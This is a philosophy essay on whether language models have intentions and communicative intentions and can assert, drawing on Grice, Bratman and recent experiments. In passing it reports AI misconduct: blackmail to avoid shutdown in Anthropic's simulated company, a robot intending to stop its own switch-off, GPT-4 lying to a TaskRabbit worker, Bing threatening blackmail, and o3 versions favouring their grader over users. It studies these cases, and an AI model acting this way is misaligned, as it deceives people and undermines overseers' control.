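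Ward and colleagues state this in terms of a *structural causal influence model*. This is a diagram of variables and arrows, in which some variables are the agent's decisions, others are matters of chance or consequences, and others measure how well things go for the agent, its *utility*. A *setting* $e$ fixes everything that is up to chance. An agent intends to cause outcomes $o$ in setting $e$ with action $a$ if:

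1. there is a set of outcomes $y$ that includes $o$, and a set of settings $w$ that includes $e$, such that the action causes $y$ in $w$;
2. guaranteeing that some other action $a'$ also caused $y$ in $w$ would make $a'$ just as good for the agent as $a$;
3. no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough to make $a'$ just as good.

With $U$ for utility, the second clause amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', \; y \text{ guaranteed in } w] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

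where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The definition uses *sets* of outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice may give to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, when none of these alone would have persuaded her. The third clause excludes outcomes that play no part in the decision, such as getting the charity's newsletter.

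One of Ward and colleagues' examples is a program that recommends videos. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and it knows which each user prefers. Unless a video is addictive, people watch it only if it is the kind they like. The program's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. If it shows everyone what they like, everyone watches, and its expected utility is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$$

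Now compare this with showing everyone comedy. Only the comedy lovers watch, so the expected utility is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

But if the drama lovers were guaranteed to watch whatever the program showed them, showing everyone comedy would also yield 1. So when the program shows them drama, it intends them to watch. Suppose watching also makes them late for work. Guaranteeing only that they are late would leave the value of showing everyone comedy at 0.5, so their lateness is a side effect that the program doesn't intend.

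The definition also covers the means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee may have to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. If any of these steps were guaranteed to happen anyway, the robot could skip it. So under this definition it intends every step, including staying switched on.

The definition has two versions, which place different requirements on a system's internals. In the *subjective* version, the diagram represents the agent's view of the world, so the agent must have something like beliefs and preferences. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over.

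In the *behavioural* version, the diagram represents the real situation, and one observes whether the agent acts differently when an outcome is guaranteed. This doesn't require the system to have any particular internal structure. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does the best it can in each altered situation and changes its behaviour only to gain utility.

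Language models don't always do the best they can, so the behavioural version can miss an intention. If an agent has edited a program and runs its tests again after learning that they all passed, it may not have been running them to find out whether they passed, or it may have failed to adapt to what it had learned. The behavioural version can also be too broad. Like Dennett's intentional stance, it attributes intentions to very simple systems, such as a thermostat, which doesn't switch on the heating in a room that is already warm enough. Because neither version requires an agent to have *settled* on anything, passing the test shows at most that a model aims at something.

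### Are language models full agents?

Cappelen and Dever make the strongest claim, that ChatGPT is a full agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from the network's workings or a theory of mind, and they take these descriptions literally. They then add the plausible premises that answering a question requires knowledge, that knowledge requires belief, and that acting requires intention.

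Cappelen and Dever's argument depends heavily on the link between acting and intending. A thermostat also acts, in some sense, when it turns on the heating, so they would need to show that making a suggestion is an action in a richer sense. Even for people the link isn't straightforward, since Bratman's video-game player hits a target intentionally without having intended, in the planning sense, to hit it.

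Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is robust, but regard it as an open question whether models have stable dispositions to act. A person who wants a quiet life, for example, will tend to avoid noisy flats, jobs and friends. If a chatbot seems to want something under one prompt but not under a slightly different one, it may have no lasting desire. Part of the case for intentions, however, does not depend on long-lasting dispositions. Lederman and Mahowald take a model's ability to introduce new names as some evidence of intentions, and an intention to use a name in a certain way needs to last only for a conversation.

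Stone and Stojnić object that developers train chatbots to optimise a reward, and that optimising a reward doesn't involve committing to anything. This fits Williams's finding that models do worst on commitment.

Stone and Stojnić's objection is right about the training process. A reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a model's weights, and the algorithm isn't committed to anything. But a process without commitments can produce a system that has them. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring. It has no plans, yet it produced human beings, who make plans. So the objection shows that optimising a reward isn't enough for commitment, but not that a model trained this way can't have any.

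### Commitment in agents that work for a day

The objection is most convincing for a chatbot that answers one question at a time and has little to commit itself to. By late 2026, however, models working as agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent on such a task has to make decisions early and build on them later, because it would never finish if it kept reconsidering them. For example, if it stores a shop's orders in one format in the morning, the program it writes in the afternoon has to read that format.

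Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason training might favour planning in such systems. In pretraining, failing to plan does a model little harm, because the training text supplies the right next word whatever the model predicted. In reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, a poor early choice makes everything after it harder. On a long task, this should favour models that choose carefully and stick to their choice.

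Still, an agent can behave consistently without having decided anything. Most of the models Ma and Rui tested kept to the rhyme by looking back at the first line. Likewise, an agent might keep to its task by rereading its instructions and files at every step and working out afresh what to do next.

Bratman's point that intentions persist through small changes, but not once they become impossible to carry out, suggests a way to tell whether an agent is committed to a plan or decides afresh at each step. Suppose an agent picks one of two equally good ways of storing the orders. Halfway through, the experimenters make the other way slightly better. An agent that decides afresh will be inclined to switch if the gain outweighs the work of switching, while a committed agent will tend to carry on. The experimenters then make the chosen way impossible. If the agent still carries on, it is just being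 rigid. Carrying on in the first case and changing course in the second would be good evidence of commitment in Bratman's sense.

Many language model agents write down a plan and reread it later, and changing the written plan may change what they do. The network and its notes together may therefore have a commitment that the network alone lacks. This needn't count against the agent having intentions, because people also rely on diaries and lists.

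Stone and Stojnić could reply that commitment also involves a norm. A person who drops an intention for no reason has made a mistake by their own standards, whereas an agent that drops its plan merely gets a lower score. But a capable agent may also treat such lapses as errors, detecting that it has drifted from its plan and returning to it. Whether the agent is then following a norm or only has a mechanism for correcting errors depends partly on one's theory of mind. An interpretationist would be satisfied with a stable enough pattern, while a deep theorist would also want to find a state that maintains the plan. Even if the objection from commitment succeeded, it would not settle whether models have intentions in the everyday sense, because that sense also includes merely aiming at something.

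### What would such an agent be aiming at?

Suppose an agent writes a program and keeps revising it until it passes its tests. The agent could be aiming to give the user a working program, to make the tests pass, or to get a good score from whatever grades its work. As long as the same behaviour achieves all three aims, that behaviour doesn't show which one the agent has.

For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, to see which it would follow. Versions from later in the run more often followed what they had been taught the grader wanted.

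The method follows the logic of ordinary explanations of behaviour, in which we infer what someone wants from what they believe and what they do. It also fits Ward and colleagues' definition, since an agent that works only for its grader's approval should stop putting effort into the program once that approval is guaranteed.

Given this experiment, "optimising a reward" can mean two things, and the difference matters for Stone and Stojnić's objection. Training always optimises a reward, whatever the model comes to aim at. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that training can also make a model favour what its grader wants. In that case, the reward, or something close to it, is part of the model's own goal.

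But the content remains uncertain, as it did for the record of the lighthouse that everyone puts on the wrong island. A model that sides with the grader might be aiming to get a high score, to win the grader's approval or to do what any evaluator wants. A further experiment could distinguish these aims by describing a grader whose scores don't reflect its wishes. A growing tendency to side with the grader is more like a standing preference than an intention to do a particular thing, though it would influence which intentions a model formed.

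To test an agent's goals, researchers may need to look at its behaviour and its internal states together. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established way to attribute goals to such agents reliably. They propose combining both kinds of evidence and try this on an agent navigating a grid.

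Whether models have intentions matters in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic described some agents' conduct as reckless but not concealed. That distinction depends on intention, because concealing something means trying to keep others from finding out about it.

### Whose intention would it be?

If a chatbot plans to end a line with "rabbit", it isn't obvious what has the plan. One candidate is the network, a fixed set of weights with copies that may be running in millions of conversations at once. One copy may be writing about a rabbit while another helps someone fill in a tax form. No single person could act on so many intentions together. But the weights are the same in every conversation, so they can't hold the plan for this particular line.

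The plan exists in one text and in the activations that the network computes for it. This suggests that the plan belongs to the *conversation*, meaning the network as it runs on that text. The plan ends when the conversation ends, unless the agent has saved it in its notes.

A third candidate is the character the model portrays. Lindsey describes Claude models as trained to take part in a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. Lindsey addressed this character when asking whether "bread" was an accident, and the model had to decide whether the word was the character's own. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie their internal states to the Assistant rather than to the user or anyone else in the text.

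The portrayal can also affect what a model reports about itself. Anthropic's "helpful-only" models share a pretrained network with its commercial models but are post-trained differently so that they refuse less. Some of these variants often claimed to notice a planted thought when there was none. So two Assistants may describe their intentions differently because of their post-training, rather than because they were about to do different things.

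A model can write a character who has an intention the model lacks, just as a novelist can write a murderer without intending to kill anyone. Suppose a model writes a scene in which a buyer wants to pay as little as possible for a house and the seller wants as much as possible. The model intends at most to write the scene, because if it had both characters' intentions, it would be trying to lower the price and raise it.

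One could treat the Assistant in the same way, as a character whose intentions are part of a fiction. This works reasonably well while the model only produces text for someone to read, but less well when the Assistant can use tools. Unlike a character in a story, an Assistant that decides to delete a file and issues the command deletes a real file. It is hard to explain that deletion by an intention that exists only in a fiction. The obvious candidate for having the intention is the running system that portrays the Assistant and acts on its decisions.

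Some aims, however, may extend beyond a single conversation. The tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured came from training, so it is in the weights and can appear in any new conversation. If it is an aim at all, it belongs to the network, or at least to that version of it. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" belongs to one conversation. An agent's decision to delete a file could involve both, if a preference from training shapes a plan the agent forms during the task.

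## Can a model intend its reader to recognise what it means?

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are going to preserve green beans by boiling the jars, and it replies that this is dangerous and that they need a pressure canner. A person who wrote the same reply would normally have a communicative intention. By Grice's three clauses, that person would intend:

1. that the reader come to believe that boiling the jars is dangerous;
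2. that the reader recognise that the writer intends this;
3. that the reader believe it on the basis of that recognition.

Some models choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it, but that is an aim about words. Grice's clauses require the writer to intend effects on the reader's mind, and each clause requires more than the one before. The intended effects don't have to occur. A person who wrote the warning still meant that boiling the jars is dangerous, even if the reader ignores it. So users' reactions to a chatbot can't settle whether it has a communicative intention.

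### Does it aim at any effect on the reader?

Frankish thinks that language models fail at the first clause, although he is willing to attribute beliefs to them. When he questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac, it answered that Balzac had married in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv, that he was not in Rome that day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. It also worked out where a woman called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married. Frankish argues that one could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

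On Dennett's theory, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People depend on one another, so they have reasons to inform, warn and persuade. Frankish can't see what a chatbot would gain by informing anyone. If it gains nothing, something else has to explain why it writes.

Frankish explains the model's answers by saying that it wants to play what he calls the *chat game*. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to give answers that are cooperative by human standards. He takes those standards from another part of Grice's work, the maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He compares the model to a chess computer, whose moves one can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, without also supposing that it enjoys winning. On Frankish's account, ChatGPT said that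 Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believed that this was true and relevant, and therefore a good move. It did not want anyone to believe the answer. The warning about the beans is also a good move in the game, made without any desire that the reader believe it.

Frankish argues that people aren't just playing the chat game, even though their speech alone could be described that way, because their speech is connected with everything else they do. Someone who warns a friend about the beans may also take the jars away. This was a good reason to treat the chatbots of 2024 differently from people, but it applies less well to agents that use tools. Suppose an agent asks a user for a password, waits for it and logs in. If the user sends the wrong one, the agent explains which account it meant. We can predict this whole sequence by attributing to the agent a desire that the user supply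 the password, but we couldn't predict the login from a desire to make good conversational moves. The agent may have no needs, but Frankish grants a desire to the chess computer, which has no needs either.

### Reward and the absent reader

Stone and Stojnić have a different reason for doubting the first clause. During post-training, developers often use a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human raters which replies people prefer and then scores the chatbot's replies. Nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey a particular proposition. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks which of two claims is right and adds that they think it is the first. A reward model that favours the word "yes" might give a high score to "Yes, it's the first" when the first is right, and to "Yes, it's the second" when the second is right.

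The scores also reflect the combined preferences of raters, not those of the people now reading the chatbot's replies. A rater may prefer a reply because it is polite or flattering, whether or not it would give anyone a true belief. Stone and Stojnić add that newer techniques, such as retrieving documents or writing out reasoning before answering, constrain what a chatbot writes, but the same reward model still determines which reply is chosen.

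These points show that training doesn't directly reward a model for informing its current reader, but not what the model has come to aim at. A child may learn to say "thank you" because it pleases her parents, but when she later thanks a shopkeeper, she is addressing the shopkeeper, not her parents. Bonard makes a similar point about pretraining in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* A network whose original goal is to complete text might develop intermediate goals, such as working out what the writer was trying to communicate, because they make the text easier to complete. Bonard claims only that nobody can rule this out by looking at the training algorithm, not that it happens.

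Some kinds of training would also reward effects on an audience more directly. If developers trained an agent on tasks that it could complete only by getting a simulated customer to understand a bill, its reward would depend on what the customer came to believe. But the agent might learn to please its grader and treat the customer as a means to a score. It would then resemble a student who explains photosynthesis in an exam to get a good mark, not to teach the examiner biology.

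### When the aim has to stay hidden

In 2023, GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that this showed GPT-4 had the equivalent of a theory of mind, the capacity to represent mental states and use them to predict and explain behaviour. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that popular accounts of the incident overstated GPT-4's agency. The incident is now poor evidence of what models can do, but it illustrates how one of the first two clauses can be met without the other.

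GPT-4 had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Taken at face value, this means it aimed to affect the worker's mind by keeping the worker from believing that it was a robot. But the plan would have failed if the worker had recognised that aim, as would the plan of the person who plants the handkerchief in Grice's example. Bonard contrasts that example with a scene in which the detective asks who the murderer could be, and a man called Ludo looks him in the eye and theatrically throws down a handkerchief that they both know belongs to someone called Merel. Ludo wants the detective to suspect Merel, just as the person who plants a handkerchief wants the detective to suspect its owner, but only Ludo communicates anything.

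But a lie differs from a planted handkerchief because the liar doesn't hide the intention to be believed. A person who falsely claims to have a vision impairment hides the truth and the motive for lying, but the lie works because the listener takes it as a sincere answer to the question. So GPT-4's message could have involved an open intention that the worker believe it had a vision impairment, together with a hidden intention that the worker not suspect it was a robot. The reasoning that OpenAI published is evidence for the hidden intention.

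### Tiehen's causal argument

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that no language model could have either intention. He leaves open whether models have intentions at all, but claims they can't have intentions about mental states because they lack a theory of mind. If he is right, a model can't intend to give a reader a belief. The second clause is even harder to satisfy, because it requires the model to intend that the reader recognise another of its intentions.

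Tiehen's first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if one changed one of them. In Murcia, in Spain, church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more probable on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. In symbols,

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{prayer}) > P(\text{rain})$$

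The economists who studied the records explain this by drought. A long dry spell made people pray, and in that region it also tended to come before rain. If so, a church that prayed on a day picked at random would not make rain any likelier:

$$P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{prayer})) = P(\text{rain})$$

Here $do(\text{prayer})$ means that someone intervenes to make the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been. The records alone can't show that the second formula is true, because the same correlation would exist if prayer caused rain. Pearl concludes that a system can't get causal knowledge from correlations unless it starts with some causal assumptions. He thinks standard neural networks start with none.

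The second premise is that theory of mind is a causal theory. According to a leading view in psychology, the *theory-theory*, people understand one another using an unspoken theory of how mental states cause other mental states and behaviour. In Tiehen's toy version, bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Somebody could learn the words "pain" and "anxiety" as names for whatever states play those roles, but only if they already understood "causes".

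Tiehen imagines that the church in Murcia uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests. Whenever someone mentions a drought, it writes "Please God, make it rain", just as a member of the church staff would. Tiehen denies that it is praying, since it has no idea that anybody might recognise what it wants and respond. (He goes on to conclude that models can't make assertions, which needs a further premise about what assertion is.)

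Both premises are open to challenge. The text that models learn from contains statements about causes and reports of experiments as well as records of what happened together, and a person can learn from a book that drought explains the pattern in Murcia. Tiehen could reply that this person already knows what a cause is. But models trained as agents also intervene. When an agent changes a line of a program and runs it, it sees the result of its own intervention. Pearl's premise is about systems that learn only from correlations, and these agents learn from interventions too. Their training mostly concerns programs, though, and an agent might learn how code responds to changes without learning how people do.

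As for the second premise, some psychologists and philosophers hold that people understand others by *simulation*, using their own minds as a model of someone else's. For example, a person might imagine being in a friend's place and predict that the friend will be annoyed. Tiehen sets this view aside and invites readers who hold it to treat his conclusion as conditional on the theory-theory.

### Tests of false belief

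An obvious objection to Tiehen is that models do well on psychologists' tests of theory of mind. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children have to say where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", they must take account of a belief they know is false.

Because the story of Sally and Anne appears in many texts, a model might have memorised the answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two early attempts to deal with this. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could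 see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks, but after changes like this one it still answered as if the person's belief were false.

Later tests were harder. One program, ExploreToM, generates stories in which characters come and go, talk and move things, and searches for those that are hardest for models. GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions about these stories correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B got none right. But adults also fail some altered versions of the standard tasks, so it is unclear how far such failures distinguish models from people.

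Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, adapted ExploreToM to newer models and asked them to produce beliefs in characters instead of reporting them. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. It could send characters in and out of rooms and move or alter objects, but it couldn't talk to anyone. One solution is to let Liam see the machine in the kitchen, send him out and then move it to the lobby. Harder tasks involved a belief about another character's belief, or up to three goals that all had to hold at the end. Of the 600 tasks, set in places such as a hotel and a military base, 440 required a false belief. For comparison, the models also did question-and-answer versions of the tasks.

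| Model | False-belief tasks solved by acting | Same tasks as questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Forty people tried the acting version, and GPT-5 was the only model that did better. People's success varied less across settings than the models' did, which may mean that the models relied more on how a task was worded. These tasks were not selected for difficulty, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on ExploreToM's worst cases.

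These results come closer to answering Tiehen than quiz results do, because a model has to foresee what its own actions will lead someone to believe. They don't refute him, because whatever is correlated with a belief in these tasks also causes it. In ordinary stories, people who see an object in a room believe it is there, and letting Liam see the machine causes him to believe it is there. A model that knew only the correlation could therefore choose the right action.

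A better test would have the same structure as the case of prayer and rain. Suppose everyone in an office who wears a blue badge knows the door code, because the guards hand out both at the same briefing. The model has to make sure Liam knows the code, and it can either give him a spare badge or send him to the briefing. Choosing the briefing would show some grasp of what causes knowledge, especially if the researchers used invented objects and customs that no training text describes.

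Slater and colleagues' tasks are also limited as evidence about Grice because they are deliberately non-conversational. A model that arranges for Liam to see the coffee machine is like the person who plants the handkerchief. It aims to produce a belief, at least for the length of the task, but does not need Liam to recognise that aim. Strong results therefore support the first clause but do not test the other two.

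### What happens inside the model

Tiehen suggests that models score well because they learn how mental *words*, such as "belief" and "pain", go together with other words. People can't see one another's mental states and have to infer them, but a model can read the word "pain" as easily as the word "crying". So it could answer questions about Sally without inferring any hidden causes.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside two models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to see how they produce their answers. They used three kinds of task with the same structure. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner moves it after she leaves. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before the owner moves it. In the third, a short Python program copies a list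 and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old value. Each task also had a version in which the belief, photograph or variable is up to date.

The researchers then transplanted the output of one *attention head*, a small part of the network that moves information between tokens, from one prompt to another to see whether the answer changed. One group of heads, in layers 29 to 35 of 48, registered whether the belief, photograph or copy still matched the world. Later heads retrieved the answer. The heads that mattered in the first group were largely the same across all three tasks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90.

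For each task, they also computed the typical difference in these heads' activity between outdated and up-to-date cases, then added it to the heads' activity as the model read a story about belief. The difference from photographs shifted the model's answer slightly more than the one from beliefs, and the one from Python programs had 75% as much effect. Transfer in the other directions was weaker. For example, the difference from beliefs had 36% as much effect on the Python task as that task's own.

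The Python programs contain no mental words and no people, so associations among mental words can't fully explain how this model answers. Tiehen's proposal is wrong in that respect, or at least incomplete. But the finding also supports his doubts about what the tests measure. A mechanism that detects an outdated record is not a theory of how beliefs cause actions, because an outdated photograph doesn't cause anyone to act. People seem to differ from the model here, since one region of the human brain responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs.

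A model that uses a shared mechanism could still represent beliefs, just as someone who uses the same arithmetic for apples and money can still think about money. This depends on whether the rest of the network treats Alice's outdated belief as something that will cause her to go to Elm Avenue, which Sahin and colleagues didn't test. They also note that their method might have missed mechanisms specific to belief, and that they didn't study how models attribute intentions.

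Tiehen's other reply to the test scores is that theory of mind is extremely useful, so a model that had it should use it all the time outside the laboratory, by pleading, bargaining or making threats. He mentions that Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it did nothing more and had no visible goal. He says regular threats of blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence of theory of mind than test scores.

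There is now some evidence of that kind. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in a simulated company. Some of them learned from its emails that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair, and they threatened to reveal it unless he cancelled the shutdown. A threat is more informative here than a lie, because it works only if its target recognises what the writer wants him to do. At face value, these models intended the executive to recognise their intention, as the second clause requires. But Anthropic had left them few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

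### Recognising an intention and having one

In Kwon's experiment, the model is the reader. The prompts described 60 things that someone had made, such as a birdhouse, each in two versions. One version began by saying that the sender was proud of the thing, and the other by asking for blunt criticism. Both ended with the same words, and Kwon applied the probe only after them, so that it couldn't succeed by detecting a difference in the ending.

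Kwon also tested the probe on phrasings that were not in its training data. The probe was right every time in all six models, which came from four families (Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi). A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, no better than chance. In a harder version, the sender never said what they wanted. They mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it was going in their portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. The probe then scored between 87% and 95%, while the word-counting classifier scored 65%.

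The models did not always act on this information. When the sender wanted appreciation, Llama-3.1-8B and the two smaller Qwen models avoided giving unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. In the smallest Qwen model, Kwon raised the figure from 65% to 98% by adding a pattern closely related to the one the probe had found. The added pattern was almost unrelated to the one for offering feedback in general, so the model seems to represent what the sender wanted separately from its tendency to give advice.

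The probe detects the response that the sender hopes for, which Kwon calls "communicative intent". In Grice's analysis, this belongs to the first clause of the *sender's* intention. The probe doesn't show whether the model also represents that the sender wants this hope to be recognised.

Recognising a communicative intention is not the same as having one. A pedestrian who sees a policeman wave at a driver understands what the policeman wants, but isn't telling the driver anything. Similarly, a model may detect that a user wants praise, and may even give it, without intending the user to recognise anything about the model.

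Researchers could test whether a model also has communicative intentions of its own by comparing two uses of the same sentence. Suppose the model writes "The bridge is closed" to a user who is about to drive there, and then writes it as an example for a grammar lesson. If the model's internal state differed between the two cases, researchers could induce the first state during the grammar lesson. If the model then checked whether the user had understood, or objected when the user treated the sentence as an exercise, that would be evidence of an intention to tell the user something, and of some concern that the user recognise that intention.

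### The reader's reason

A writer can want readers to recognise an aim without relying on that recognition to convince them. Herod openly showed Salome the head of John the Baptist, but the head alone was enough to convince her that he was dead. A chatbot does something similar when it tells a programmer that line 12 contains an error and quotes the line. The programmer can see the mistake, and would have been just as sure of it after finding the line by accident. The warning about the beans is different because most cooks can't test a jar for botulism and have to take the writer's word.

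However, people can take a chatbot's word without thinking about its intentions. A driver believes the fuel gauge because gauges are usually right, and many people may trust chatbots for the same reason. A model with an accurate picture of its users could sensibly expect them to recognise an intention if they take the chatbot to be telling them something, but not if they trust it only as they would a gauge.

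Stone and Stojnić ask what the third clause could mean for a system that learns by maximising a reward. The reward model scores a text regardless of whether a reader believed it because of its evidence, its tone or a recognised intention. Two models could therefore write the same replies and earn the same rewards even if only one relied on readers recognising its intention. So ordinary preference training gives little reason to expect such a specific intention, though a model could still have one.

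Behaviour could still provide some evidence. Suppose one user says they trust the chatbot but never open links, while another says they don't believe anything chatbots tell them but will read an official leaflet. A writer who understood how testimony works would warn the first user directly and send the second the leaflet. A model that adapted like this, even in unfamiliar situations and without being told to, would be treating the reader's trust as part of what makes its words effective.

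### Is Grice's standard too high?

People don't always satisfy the third clause either. Someone who argues step by step for a conclusion wants the listener to accept it because of the premises, and Grice discussed such cases in 1969. Attah argues more generally that those who deny that models have communicative intentions rely on strong Gricean assumptions about linguistic competence, which are empirically untenable even for humans. Once we drop those assumptions and compare human and model architectures fairly, Attah sees no good reason to think that models lack communicative intentions.

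This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that speakers run through Grice's clauses before they speak, but Grice didn't think so. A Gricean can say that the clauses describe what people are disposed to do. Someone who has warned a friend about the beans will repeat the warning if the friend didn't hear it, and will protest if the friend takes it as a joke. It would be reasonable to require similar dispositions of a model. Even if Grice's standard is too high for people, someone would still have to state a lower one, and models would have to meet it.

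Bonard proposes listing the mental capacities that the best theory of human communication requires, finding tests that reveal them, and giving those tests to the machine. Results like those of people count as evidence that the machine can communicate with us. The procedure assumes functionalism. One of the capacities is working out what people mean beyond what they say. If Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party and Pauline answers "He forgot his wallet", Adrien will gather that there is no beer. ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same interpretation when Bonard tested it on this example.

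As Bonard recognises, a machine can pass a test without having the capacity the test is supposed to reveal. An image classifier may seem to recognise cows but fail when there is no grass behind them. Bonard therefore wants tests of internal processing as well as of answers, which Kwon and Sahin and colleagues provide. But passing a test of pragmatic inference would show only that a model is a good *hearer*. A full set of tests would also have to cover what the model does when its reader misunderstands it.

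Infants are a reason to look for a less demanding account of speakers too. A one-year-old points at a biscuit, looks at her father, and complains if he hands her a cup. She seems to be communicating, but she probably isn't thinking about whether her father recognises her intentions. Philosophers such as Richard Moore, whom Bonard cites, have therefore asked what the simplest cases of meaning something require in young children and other animals. A thin account might keep the first clause but let the intended response be an action instead of a belief. It might also replace the other two clauses with a requirement that the speaker openly address the audience, as the child does by catching her father's eye.

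If a thin account is right, Tiehen's argument is much weaker, because a speaker can want a biscuit from someone without having a concept of belief. It doesn't follow that chatbots communicate, because the child does something to get her father's attention, whereas a chatbot's reply goes to the user automatically, whether or not the model is trying to reach anyone. An agent that can choose when and how to contact people is a better candidate. Suppose it emails a warning that a server is about to run out of space, finds that nobody has opened the message, and phones the engineer on duty. It stops when the engineer says she has understood. If it did this without following a rule to do so, it would be behaving much like the child, who keeps pointing until her father looks.

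## Can a model assert, lie or mislead?

A sentence can be false without anyone having asserted it. If a grammar book uses "Lisbon is the capital of Spain" to illustrate word order, the sentence is false, but the book's author hasn't asserted it. To *assert* something is to put it forward as true, so that others can take the speaker's word for it and complain if it turns out to be wrong. So even if a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meaning, the chatbot may not be asserting them. To lie, a speaker must also believe that what they assert is false.

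Philosophers disagree about whether assertion requires a communicative intention. On a view close to Grice's, someone who asserts that the bridge is closed intends a listener to believe it because the listener recognises that intention. Tiehen's conclusion that models can't make assertions needs some premise of this kind. But a witness can assert that she was at home even if she is sure the jury won't believe her. Her case fits better with the American philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something means committing oneself to it, and so owing reasons for it if asked.

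Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, draws on Brandom to argue that debates about reference leave the question of factuality largely open. A chatbot might refer to Peano every time it used his name and still give him a different birthplace in each conversation. A person who asserted all of these birthplaces would be obliged to explain the contradiction, and the question is whether a chatbot can have such an obligation.

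### The least a model does with words

Green holds that language models perform *phatic* acts, which means they utter words as words of a language. Austin distinguished two more demanding acts. A speaker who also understands the words performs a *locutionary* act, and a speaker who is committed to what they say performs an *illocutionary* act, such as claiming or reporting something.

The differences show up in how we report speech. If Mitch repeats the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, we can report that Mitch said, "Mbwa anabweka." If he understands it, we can report that he said that the dog barks. We can report that he *claimed* that the dog barks only if he was committed to it. An actor who speaks the line in a play isn't committed to it, so we can't report that he claimed it.

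Green holds that a chatbot's sentence can be false even if the chatbot understands nothing, because words keep their usual meaning in a phatic act. Green says Bender, Gebru and colleagues overlook this when they infer a lack of meaning from a lack of communicative intent. But Green stays neutral on whether models can perform illocutionary acts, such as assertion.

### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for being able to assert. The speaker must produce outputs with a *descriptive function*, meaning roughly that they serve to represent how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn add the second condition because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms. People who make false claims can expect others to reproach them or to believe them less next time.

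A base model fails the first condition. As *Chatting with Bots* (2024) explains the argument, the function of its outputs might be just to be statistically probable. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, support in reliable sources), may meet the first condition, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that they still fail the second.

Neither condition requires a communicative intention, so on this theory a system could assert something without wanting anyone to recognise anything. Current models don't meet the theory's requirements for assertion because they lack a certain standing among other speakers.

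A model may meet the first condition for some subjects but not others. If raters reward compliments, for example, its praise for a user's poem may have only the function of pleasing people.

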